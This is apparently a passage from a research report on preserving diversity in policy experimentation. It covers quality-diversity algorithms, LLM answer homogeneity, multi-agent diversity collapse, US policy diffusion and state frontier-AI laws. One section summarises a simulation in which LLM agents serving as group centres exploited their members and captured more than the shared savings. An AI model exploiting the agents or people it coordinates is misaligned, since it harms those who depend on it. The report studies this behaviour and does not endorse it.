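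*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) put a different language model on each of four islands. The models wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer memory. One descriptor combined a program's length with how long it survived, and the other was the share of memory it touched. At the end of each round, every island sent its best program to the others. Each receiving island used the imported program as an opponent but stored it only if the program's cell was empty, so an import never displaced a local solution.

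The combined archive of the four models filled 80.6% of the cells and had a QD-score of 45.90. A single model with the same total number of model calls filled 63.0% and scored 20.46, while four copies of one model filled 59.0% and scored 29.85. (A figure caption in the paper gives the four copies the highest QD-score, which contradicts the results table, but both show the four different models filling the most cells.) Separating identical models onto islands therefore did not increase coverage. When the islands ran different models, 45% of the programs that reached the GPT-5.2 island from other islands fell into empty cells, compared with 9% when every island ran GPT-5.2. Donaghy and Rastogi tested only this game.

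### Descriptors, luck and the number of trials

Someone has to choose the descriptors, and the archive protects only the differences they measure. The homelessness grid records cost and strictness but not whether people live in shelters or flats, so a shelter policy can replace a flat policy in the same cell. Adding descriptors soon produces too many cells. Four descriptors with three levels each make 81 cells, more than fifty governments could fill with one policy each.

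Archives without fixed cells have their own problems. Cully and Demiris describe archives in which a slightly better solution can replace a more unusual neighbor. Over time, the collection loses solutions at its edges and becomes crowded in the middle. *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, uses a language model to decide whether each new entry differs enough from its nearest neighbors. The archive kept growing, but the average difference in meaning between entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. The new entries probably fell within the range the archive already covered. A coordinator that counts distinct policies could similarly mistake a rising count for greater variety.

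As one remedy, Mouret and Clune suggest starting with large cells and dividing them later. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) has a language model propose descriptors and runs several grids at once, so a solution that loses its place in one grid may keep it in another. The choice of descriptors may also matter less than it seems, since Cully and colleagues got similar results with their damaged robot when they picked six descriptors at random from a list of 63. But they needed only a varied stock of gaits, whereas a coordinator may care about particular differences.

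Luck is a bigger problem for policies than for simulated robots. Suppose every policy in a cell would really keep 50% of clients housed, but each trial gives a reading of either 40% or 60%, with equal chances. After five trials, the archive has a 97% chance of holding a reading of 60%. A policy that is truly better, at 55%, with readings of 45% or 65%, would then replace the stored policy only half the time. Qin and colleagues note that most quality-diversity methods assume no such noise. Testing the stored policy again before replacing it would help, but it uses up trials.

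Neumann, Dumuid and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Diversity for Reliable Data Driven Time-Use Optimization*, penalize uncertainty instead. They search for good ways for children to divide up the day, using predictions from data on more than 1,000 children. Within each cell, they keep the schedule with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a multiple of the prediction's uncertainty. This makes the recommendations more reliable, but it also steers the search towards familiar schedules, because uncertainty is greatest for schedules unlike those in the data. Hedden and Raghavan's bonus for options with little data has the opposite effect. A coordinator might use the bonus to decide what to try next and the penalty to decide what to recommend.

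The hardest weakness to fix is the number of trials these algorithms need. Some methods use a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts scores so that the program runs full tests only on promising candidates. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) use the fact that the best solutions of different kinds tend to have a lot in common. A program wastes fewer trials if it concentrates on variations that preserve those shared traits. Cully and colleagues did nearly all of their testing in simulation and ran only a handful of trials on the real robot. That works only if the simulation is good, and Cully and Demiris warn that solutions found in simulation often fail in reality.

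### What changes when the solutions are policies

Fifty governments that each tried one new policy a year would need 800,000 years to match the 40 million trials behind the walking robot. They could fill a grid of nine cells, but not one of thousands. Because they could not rely on random changes to turn up something good, each trial would have to start from a reasoned guess.

Computers can also store weak solutions with almost no downside. Once the robot's program has scored a slow gait, the gait is just 36 numbers in a file. But if a town runs a policy that keeps 35% of its clients housed when another would keep 90% housed, maintaining variety leaves more people without housing. The coordinator can stop the policy and keep the record, but only after some people have lived under it. The record is also less complete than the robot's file, because a housing program depends on trained staff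 and cooperative landlords, who may be gone by the time anyone wants to restart it.

Officials who support a program may lobby to keep it after it has lost its place, or raise its score by turning away the clients who are hardest to house. Because policies compete against others of their kind, a town with mediocre results may also be tempted to escape comparison by claiming that its policy is the only one of its kind. The coordinator therefore needs descriptors that outsiders can measure.

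In most quality-diversity problems, the solution in one cell has no effect on the score in another, but towns affect one another. If strict rules in one town drive homeless people to a lenient neighbor, the strict town's results may improve while the neighbor's get worse, and neither score measures what the policy would achieve if every town adopted it. Core War has a mild version of this problem, since a program's score depends on its current opponents. Donaghy and Rastogi dealt with it by also testing the winners against a fixed set of human-written programs. Governments have no such fixed test, so a coordinator would have to track where people go and count them in both towns' results.

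### Lessons that carry over

A coordinator can limit competition to policies of the same kind even when trials are expensive, because this only changes which results it compares. Cheap policies can then improve by competing with each other, without having to beat expensive ones. But because the policies affect people, the coordinator also needs a minimum standard, which MAP-Elites lacks. Qin and colleagues describe a related family of methods, evolutionary diversity optimization, which maximizes variety among solutions that meet a set level of quality. With a minimum score of 0.50, the coordinator would keep four policies from the updated homelessness grid in use (0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90) and keep the other three only as records.

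Records of abandoned options are worth keeping because conditions change, as they did for the damaged robot. They should include the circumstances of the trial as well as the score, so that a later reader can judge whether the reasons for failure still apply. However, Cully and Demiris cite experiments in which erasing all but ten stored solutions every 100,000 generations eventually filled 20% more cells and raised average quality by 50% in some set-ups. But governments cannot replace discarded options as quickly as a program can refill its archive.

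Limiting exchange also applies to governments, and it fits the evidence that slower networks can help groups on rugged problems. Donaghy and Rastogi's rule for imports suggests a mild form, in which a coordinator offers a town successful policies of kinds the town has not tried, without pressing it to replace what it has. Limits on exchange do little to preserve variety if the units would come up with the same ideas anyway. Fifty governments that rarely saw one another's results but all took advice from the same AI model might have no more variety than the four islands running copies of one model.

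## Do AI agents converge when they share a model or a leader?

AI agents that run on the same model may act alike even if they never communicate. Agents can also grow alike by influencing one another or following a leader, even if they run on different models. A coordinator can reduce the similarity that comes from a shared model by adding other models or by asking the same one for different things. To reduce the similarity that comes from influence, it has to change who sees whose work and when.

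### One model, many users

Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI help improved individual stories but made them more alike. A town that used an AI adviser to improve its homelessness plan would have no reason to notice a similar loss of variety, which shows up only when somebody compares many towns' plans.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are. They collected about 26,000 questions that real users had asked a chatbot and that have no single right answer, such as requests for a motto, and chose 100 for testing. They asked each of 25 models every question 50 times, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. To compare the answers, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Two texts with the same embedding have a similarity of 1, and unrelated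 texts score close to 0.

A model's 50 answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were built by different companies, but they used several of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. A coordinator that consults several models may therefore get less variety than it would expect from that many models.

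Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the average similarity of about 0.8 between one model's answers to the same question, but disputed what it means. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity of answers to different questions, which is 0.1 to 0.2, though they call this a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as metaphors likening time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style.

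The re-analysis also changed the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues' finding that metaphors about time formed two visible groups, one around a river and the other around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 2,150 of the original team's answers by content and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, along with many rarer images. In their own sample from 15 newer models, 85% of the answers that committed to one metaphor chose the river. If fifty governments' policies followed that pattern, about 43 would be the same. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

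Since the model sometimes produces rarer ideas, a coordinator can try to draw them out. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance, and more answers could not be classified. An AI adviser told to be original may therefore vary its wording more than the policies it recommends.

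Neither study compared the models with people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them. Both studies also gave every model the same question, whereas fifty governments would send their adviser different rules, budgets and results. The studies show that a shared model can narrow the range of ideas, but they don't show how similar its advice to different towns would be.

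### Groups of agents that talk to one another

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 AI topics. Typically, three agents discussed a topic over several rounds and then produced one proposal. The researchers ran 50 sessions per topic for each way of organizing the group. Most of the agents ran on one model, DeepSeek-V3, so that differences between these arrangements would come from the roles and rules of discussion.

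The main measure was the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. To calculate it for *n* proposals, a program puts the similarity of every pair into a table and divides each entry by *n*. The table's eigenvalues, λ, add up to 1 and describe how evenly the proposals spread across different directions of meaning. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), which is 1 if all the proposals are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. Fifty governments divided equally among five completely different policies would score 5. If 46 shared one policy and the other four each had a different one, they would score about 1.5.

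The score is better for comparing the diversity of sets than for counting ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different ideas on the same question had a similarity of roughly 0.7. If every pair among fifty different proposals had that similarity, the score would be only about 5.8. But when five PhD students judged which of two sets of proposals was more diverse, the score matched the majority's judgment 87% of the time.

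Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of group. Another AI program rated the quality of a sample of proposals from 1 to 10.

| Group | Vendi score, all topics together | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers, no leader | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| Senior leader with junior members | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior members | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
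| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

The junior groups produced the most varied and most workable proposals, though their overall quality was somewhat lower. But DeepSeek-V3, which wrote most of the proposals, also judged them, and the human check covered only diversity. The Vendi scores in the table also include differences between topics. Within a single topic, which is closer to fifty governments working on one problem, the junior groups scored 2.76 and the expert groups 2.20, a lead of 25%, compared with 74% when all topics are pooled.

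The expert groups produced the least varied output, even though their membership was the most varied. On neuroscience, they kept writing titles that combined multi-scale modeling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use, while the junior groups' titles ranged from memory replay to alternatives to a standard training method. Each expert group apparently combined its members' fields into much the same compromise. A coordinator that gave every town the same balanced panel of advisers might get similar plans from all of them, however much the advisers on each panel disagreed.

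### What a leader changes

Having a leader probably reduced variety, although leader-led groups came second for variety when all topics were pooled. Within topics, they scored 18% to 26% lower than leaderless groups of senior researchers, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed. The 26% figure is doubtful because one appendix gives the leaderless groups' score as 3.09, while figures in another imply about 1.66, which would be lower than the leader-led groups' 2.29. However, new runs at two other settings also showed lower scores for leader-led groups, with gaps of 18% and 19%.

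The transcripts suggest how a leader can make a group converge. In one neuroscience session, the leader told one member to look at brain imaging and the other at its limits and ethics. Neither proposed another direction, and the final title combined themes from the leader's opening. In about 61% of leader-led sessions, members began by agreeing with or building on an earlier speaker, while open disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. Members' contributions also stayed closer in meaning to the leader's opening (an average similarity of 0.63) than junior groups' contributions did to their first speaker's opening (0.44).

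Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. When agents discussed as equals, those described as senior produced slightly more varied proposals than those described as junior (average scores of 3.02 and 2.89). Giving firm instructions instead of open-ended ones made no significant difference. The seniority result is weak evidence because the gap is small and depends partly on the same doubtful baseline. Their explanation also fits the groups with leaders better than the expert groups, whose members had different fields but no explicit leader.

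### Larger groups, separate drafts and mixed models

Chen and colleagues also report that diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three members to seven. Most of this fall comes from dividing by the number of agents. The Vendi score rose from 3.09 to 3.32 overall, with increases in 17 of the 20 topics. Adding four agents therefore increased the variety of proposals, but by only 7%.

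Groups whose members first wrote without seeing one another's ideas began with the most diverse ideas. Groups that kept splitting into random subgroups maintained more criticism in the later rounds.

The benefit of writing alone did not reliably last into the final proposals. In a controlled comparison, senior agents who wrote alone first scored 2.67, while those who saw the whole conversation throughout scored 3.13 and did better on all 20 topics. For junior agents, the two methods scored almost the same. With GPT-5.1, writing alone scored 2.53, above the ordinary discussion format (1.66) but below the version in which everyone saw everything (2.82). One possible reason is that copies of one model start from the same ideas when they write alone.

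Mixing models was more promising. In Chen and colleagues' larger test, proposals from junior groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40 within topics, compared with 2.76 for groups running only on DeepSeek-V3. In a smaller test on five topics, mixing raised the score of expert groups by 34% but gave junior groups no benefit. The larger test's result is consistent with Donaghy and Rastogi's finding that different models on separate islands explored more widely than copies of one model.

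All these groups wrote proposals for AI research. The researchers also measured the normal variety of proposals in other fields and found that those on policy and physics clustered more tightly. They suggest that little variety may be appropriate in these fields, and that forcing more could lead models to make things up. They did not repeat the discussion format tests on policy questions.

### Many centres that act alike

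A coordinator might try to limit its own influence by dividing authority among regional centres. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) distinguishes two possible results of this, structural polycentricity (several centres hold authority) and behavioral diversity (the centres make different decisions in comparable situations). Ten regional offices with full legal independence are structurally polycentric, but they may lack behavioral diversity if the same model advises them all, and they could then all make the same mistake at once.

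Their model gives a reason to want several centres that is unrelated to experimentation. Agents can stay independent or join a group, whose members share a fixed cost of 1 per round but leave decisions to its centre. A member of a group of *m* agents bears 1/*m* of that cost and loses another 0.6 by giving up control. Joining a fairly run group is therefore worthwhile if it has at least three members, including the centre.

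The centre can exploit a member for a gain of 0.4 a round, but the member may leave after five rounds. When one member leaves a group of *m*, the centre's share of the cost rises from 1/*m* to 1/(*m* − 1), an increase of 1/6 in a group of three but only 1/42 in a group of seven. At the paper's settings, the threat of departure deters exploitation in groups of up to seven. Thirty agents would therefore need at least five centres to keep every group small enough for the threat to work.

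Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations of 20 periods, each with 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna. Five began with one centre in charge of every agent, and five began with every agent independent. At least two groups of three to seven members coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, but groups kept growing, exploiting their members, losing them and forming again. In the simulations that began with one centre, the centres took 104% of the savings from sharing costs, leaving the other members worse off than if they had stayed independent. In those that began with independent agents, the centres took 92%.

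The agents' choices depended on the model as well as the structure. The researchers gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same 1,988 decisions that Luna had faced as a centre. Sol began exploiting more members in 42% of these decisions and Luna in 32%. They made the same choice in only 66%. When only Sol chose to exploit, its written explanations were mostly about new members replacing those who left, while Luna's were about the lasting rise in costs.

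The comparison shows that changing the model can change how a centre uses its power. The paper did not test how similarly several centres would act if they shared a model. Behavioral diversity is also not always useful, since the centres here differed in how readily they took advantage of their members.

### Setting the amount of difference

In some systems, a centre can choose how much the agents under it differ. The clearest examples come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Agents that share all their settings learn quickly but follow the same policy. Giving each agent its own settings allows them to specialize, but it slows learning, and the agents sometimes still end up alike.

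Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called DiCo that combines the two. Each agent's behavior is the sum of a part common to all agents and a deviation of its own. During training, the program measures the average distance between the agents' actions in the same situations, and then multiplies every deviation by the same factor to bring that average to a chosen target:

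agent's action = common part + (target diversity ÷ current diversity) × agent's own deviation

For example, if the common part is 10 and two agents' deviations are +1 and −1, their actions are 11 and 9, which are 2 apart. If the target distance is 6, the program triples the deviations, and the actions become 13 and 7. Other methods encourage variety by adding a bonus to the reward, which changes what the agents are trying to achieve. DiCo does not change the reward but restricts the behaviors available.

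The diversity target sets how much the agents differ on average, and training determines the situations in which they differ. In one task, two agents had to reach different goals. They learned to act differently when they were between the goals and had to move in opposite directions, and to act alike when both goals lay in the same direction. When no diversity was allowed, both agents stopped halfway between the goals.

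Higher diversity targets helped when agents would otherwise duplicate one another's work. When four agents had to collect scattered food, identical agents moved as a group from one piece to the next. When agents were free to differ, two still sometimes went after the same piece, but agents with a high diversity target learned to divide up the food. In a game of tag, two chasers left to themselves both ran straight at the player they were chasing. Doubling their natural level of diversity almost doubled their reward, as they learned to spread out and cut off escape routes. In another task, training improved when diversity was set below the level the agents would have reached by themselves. These results come from simple simulations, most of them repeated only three to five times.

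The main limitation is that somebody has to know how much diversity to aim for. Bettini and colleagues suggest training agents at several levels of diversity and comparing the results, which is easy in a simulation but would be slow and costly with governments. Setting only a minimum requires less knowledge. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) adds this option, and the program then adjusts agents only when their diversity falls outside the allowed range. But diversity is measured as an average over pairs of agents, so a team could meet the target with one extreme member while the rest behaved alike.

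A centre can also specify what kind of difference it wants. *Quality-Diversity for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps an archive of whole teams, sorted by how they behave. The program picks a target behavior and rewards actions that fit it, instead of relying on random changes to produce it. In simulated robot tasks, this gave consistently strong results on best score, coverage and QD-score.

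### When different agents do better

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) analyzes mathematically when a team gains from letting its members differ. In the paper's model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One rule turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and another combines the task scores into the team's reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward that differing agents can earn minus the best that identical agents can earn.

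In a simple example, three agents each divide one unit of effort among three tasks. A task's score is the largest effort any agent gives it, and the team's reward is its lowest task score. Identical agents do best by splitting their effort equally, which earns 1/3. Three agents who each specialize in a different task earn 1, so diversity gains 2/3. If a task's score is instead the average effort, specialists also earn only 1/3, and diversity gains nothing. Diversity also gains nothing if the task score is the largest effort but the team's reward is its highest task score, because identical agents can earn 1 by putting all their effort into one task.

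Amir and colleagues proved that agents that differ outperform identical ones when a task's score rises as effort on it becomes more unequal across agents, unless identical agents would do best by all working on a single task. If the score rises as effort becomes more equal, differences among agents bring no gain. A search for policies resembles the first case when one town's success is enough to show the others what works, and the second when a service needs a similar contribution from every town.

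In learning experiments, the advantage of separate networks disappeared when agents could observe more of their surroundings, because agents with identical networks could then respond differently to different situations. Similarly, an adviser shared by fifty governments could recommend different policies to each if it had enough information about them. This would help fit policies to local conditions, but two similar towns would still get the same advice, so the coordinator could not compare how different policies work in similar places.

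## Do American states learn from one another's policies?

The American states make many of their own laws, face similar problems and can see one another's results. If they readily learned from those results, a coordinator would have little to do except collect them. Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to others policy diffusion, and have studied it among the states for more than half a century. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, a process, from convergence, the degree to which policies become alike. A policy can spread without becoming the same everywhere, because later adopters often change it. State laws on charter schools and early voting vary widely for this reason, according to Andrew Karch's 2024 guide for the Center for the Study of Federalism.

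### Four mechanisms of diffusion

Researchers usually name four mechanisms by which one government's policy can lead another to adopt it. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, define learning as looking at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopting it if it seems to have succeeded. Competition means responding to how a neighbor's policy affects one's own economy. Some states, for example, started lotteries because their residents were crossing the border to buy tickets. A state may also avoid a labor or pollution rule that could drive businesses to a neighboring state.

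Imitation means copying another government in order to resemble it, regardless of the policy's effects. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after someone else has touched it, and imitation to jumping off a garage roof because an older brother did. Coercion in the United States comes mostly from higher levels of government. The federal government got states to raise the drinking age by threatening to withhold highway money, and a state can override its cities' laws.

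Lawmakers use an experiment's results only when they learn from it, and even then they do not always look at the results that matter to the public. They may notice that a policy helped the politicians who backed it win re-election, which does not show whether the policy worked.

Shipan and Volden tried to separate the four mechanisms by studying antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They counted it as learning when a city became more likely to adopt a law once the law was widespread among other cities in its state. They counted it as imitation when a city followed the nearest larger city, and as coercion when a city held back once its state had its own law. For competition, they looked at economic spillovers between nearby cities. They found evidence of all four mechanisms. Imitation had the shortest-lived effect, and larger cities were better at learning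 and less likely to imitate.

However, their measure of learning captures only the opportunity to learn. They could not easily measure how well each city's law had worked, so they relied instead on the facts that cities rarely repealed these laws and that health researchers had found such laws effective in general.

### Why a neighbor's adoption does not prove learning

Most of the evidence on diffusion comes from event-history analysis, which resembles the methods medical researchers use to study survival. The researcher makes a table with one row for each state in each year, and a state's rows stop after the year it adopts the policy. Each row records whether the state adopted the policy that year, along with facts such as its income, its voters' leanings and how many neighbors already had the policy. The researcher then estimates how each fact changes the chance that a state without the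 policy will adopt it within the year.

Suppose states adopt a rent subsidy in 3% of years when no neighbor has one and in 9% when three neighbors do. Learning could explain the difference, but so could competition or imitation. The states may also have acted independently of one another, because rents rose across the region or one lobbyist visited every capital.

Volden developed a version of the method that compares pairs of states. Gilardi and Füglister (2008), in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*, explain it with an invented example from Switzerland. If Geneva has a policy in 2001 and Zurich switches to it in 2002, the researcher records that Zurich "imitated" Geneva. After doing this for every pair and year, the researcher can check, for example, whether governments tend to move towards the policies of nearby, similar or successful ones. But the record shows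 only that Zurich adopted a policy Geneva already had, not whether Geneva influenced the decision.

Boehmke's *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* showed that this method can find copying where there is none. If every state is independently moving toward the same policy, the later adopters will seem to follow the earlier ones. Boehmke corrects for this by accounting for whether a state had an opportunity to copy.

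Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, compared two mathematical models. In one, governments learn only from their own trials, and in the other they also learn from one another's. The two models' results are so similar that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting alone.

Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, reviewed 25 years of articles in a leading journal on state politics and found that most studies of policy diffusion still infer it from the order in which states adopt policies. Some researchers have collected more direct evidence. One team asked state officials which other states they looked to on energy policy. Most of the links the officials named helped predict adoption, even after the researchers accounted for shared borders and ideology. Another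 team compared ballot measures that passed with ones that failed, since a failed measure can teach politicians about voters but not about how the policy works.

### From neighbors to political allies

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) followed 602 policies across the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. They took 549 from an existing database and 53 from economics papers that had evaluated state laws. Both economists also worked on the study of trials in 30 cities.

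They first looked at which states start new policies, counting a state as an innovator if it adopted a policy in the first year that any state did. States with larger populations or higher incomes were no more likely to innovate, but more urban states were. In the 2022 working paper, which used a larger set of policies, larger and richer states were slightly more likely to innovate. Since 1990, Republican-leaning states have been more likely to introduce policies that later spread mainly among Republican-leaning states, and Democratic-leaning states have been more likely to introduce policies that later spread mainly among Democratic-leaning states.

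To study how policies spread, DellaVigna and Kim took the third of other states most similar to each state and checked whether that group contained more adopters than chance would predict. Suppose 16 states have adopted a policy. If 5 of them are among the 15 nearest states, as chance would predict, the measure is about 0. If 10 are, it is close to 1, its maximum. They measured similarity by distance, by demographic and economic features, and by the Republican share of the presidential vote. For party control, they compared states whose governor and both legislative chambers belonged to the same party.

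The table shows each measure's coefficient, which describes how strongly the measure predicts adoption, holding the other measures constant. A coefficient of 0.42 means that raising the measure from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of adoption in a given year by *e*⁰·⁴², or about 1.5.

| Similarity in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
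| Demographics and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

In the 2010s, raising the party measure from 0 to 1 nearly doubled a state's odds of adopting a policy. A typical state's chance of adopting a policy that year would rise from 5% to about 9%. In the 1970s, the same change raised the odds by only about 13%. The effect applies to states that one party fully controls, and states with divided governments did not follow one another.

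DellaVigna and Kim conclude that distance and similarity in what voters wanted were the best predictors until 2000. The table supports this well for the 1970s but less well for the next two decades, when several coefficients were about the same size. It shows the rise of the two political measures after 2000 much more clearly.

The researchers illustrate the change by simulating the spread of a policy that California introduces in 2000. With the coefficients from the 1990s, it spreads mostly through the West. With those from the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

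The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, followed this newer pattern. From 2014, the federal government paid the full cost of covering newly eligible people, and later 90% of it. Republican-leaning states adopted the expansion later or not at all, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited. By contrast, when Medicaid began in 1966, 37 states joined within two years, and a state's political leaning did not predict when it joined.

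Policies also spread faster than they used to, but mainly to a moderate number of states. Of the policies that states introduced in the 1980s and 1990s, 22% had reached between 11 and 20 states after ten years. Of those introduced in the 2000s and 2010s, 37% had, though this group contains only 46 policies. The share that reached more than 20 states did not change significantly. This pattern would make sense if many policies now spread quickly through one party's states and then stop.

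### Could something other than party explain the change?

Politically similar states may have voters who want similar things. DellaVigna and Kim tested this with surveys of voters' policy preferences in 33 states. They also added migration between states as a rough measure of information flows and economic competition. Similar voter preferences predicted adoption both before and after 2000. Adding these measures lowered the recent coefficient on vote share from 0.41 to 0.29, but the one on party control only from 0.58 to 0.55.

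Changes in the kinds of law states pass did not explain the result either, because party control also became more important within individual subjects such as health and education. Leaving out the South, where party loyalties had shifted, made little difference.

The best evidence that parties cause the pattern comes from 118 occasions between 1990 and 2020 when one party gained full control of a state government. In the four years after the change, the yearly chance of adopting a policy that leaned towards the new governing party was about 2 percentage points higher than in the year before, relative to policies that leaned the other way. Adoption of neutral policies did not rise. The researchers found no such effect after 141 similar changes between 1950 and 1989.

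DellaVigna and Kim also sorted some of the policies by whether economists had found them effective. If officials were following the evidence, party might matter less for the effective policies. In the 2000s and 2010s, the coefficient on party control was about the same for effective policies (0.59) as for the rest (0.62). But each group had fewer than 20 policies, and the evaluations were published between 2012 and 2021, so many states must have made their decisions before they appeared.

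Apart from the analysis of changes in party control, these results are descriptive. *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* points out that governments of the same party are likely to face similar demands from their voters. They may therefore try the same solutions at the same time without learning from one another.

In *Who Are Your Neighbors?*, Mallinson (2021) studied 556 policies from 1960 to 2014 and found that the influence of bordering states declined, while ideological similarity stayed about equally important. DellaVigna and Kim found that the influence of distance held steady, while politics became more important. Some of the disagreement may arise because DellaVigna and Kim looked at the nearest third of states instead of only bordering ones, measured party control separately and included later years. In both studies, politics became more important relative to geography.

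Party alignment leaves some variety in policy, but this variety is hard to learn from because Democratic and Republican states differ in much besides the policy. Comparing similar states with different policies would be most informative, but party alignment makes such comparisons rarer.

### Evidence that officials do learn

Some of the best evidence of learning comes from the Children's Health Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1997 to help states insure children in low-income families. States could decide who qualified, which benefits to offer and whether families paid part of the cost. Volden (2006) compared pairs of states in *States as Policy Laboratories* to study the changes they made to their programs from 1998 to 2001. States were more likely to copy a successful program than a failing one. They also tended to follow states with similar politics, populations and budgets,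 whether or not those states were nearby.

Success mattered more for changes that cut costs than for changes that raised them, and more when legislatures made the change than when agencies did. States may therefore be quicker to accept evidence that they can spend less than evidence that they should spend more.

Boehmke's criticism applies to this method. If the successful states were simply the first to choose designs the others would have reached anyway, the others would appear to have copied success. The federal program was also unusually easy to learn from, because the states shared one main aim and officials could compare how many children remained uninsured. A coordinator could try to create similar conditions in other fields.

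Experiments avoid the problem of coincidence because researchers control what officials see. Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, ran two experiments in national surveys of city officials. Each official read about another community's policy on zoning or home foreclosures and could ask to learn more. The policies involved left-leaning government intervention, and conservative officials were less interested in them than liberal officials.

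Butler and colleagues then varied the description. When it presented the policy as a success, or as one that Republicans had adopted, about two-thirds of conservatives wanted to learn more, which made them as interested as liberals who had read the basic version. A coordinator might therefore get officials to consider an opponent's idea by showing them that it worked.

Asking for more information takes an official almost no effort, however, and the 30 cities often failed to adopt even changes that had worked in their own trials. The reason the party label had an effect also matters. Butler and Pereira, in *TRENDS*, note that officials may treat an ally's support as a clue that a policy suits them, or they may just copy their allies. More information about the policy's benefits and drawbacks could change their minds in the first case but should not in the second.

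States can therefore learn from one another along party lines. A state can study its allies' policies carefully and still ignore a better trial in a state run by the other party. If all fifty states did this, each would use only part of the evidence they had produced together.

### State laws on frontier AI

Three states have passed broadly similar laws regulating frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The dates and audit rules in the table come partly from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier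 AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Public safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

California defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computational operations (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Both California and New York place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, California's law addresses incidents that injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Illinois also limits its audit requirement to large frontier developers.

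The laws differ more in their details. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York gives them 72 hours. California also gives employees who report dangers protections that New York's law does not.

Some of these differences revive ideas that California had rejected. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits and reports within 72 hours. California's governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 at first required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them. New York now has the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has the audits.

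### Is this learning?

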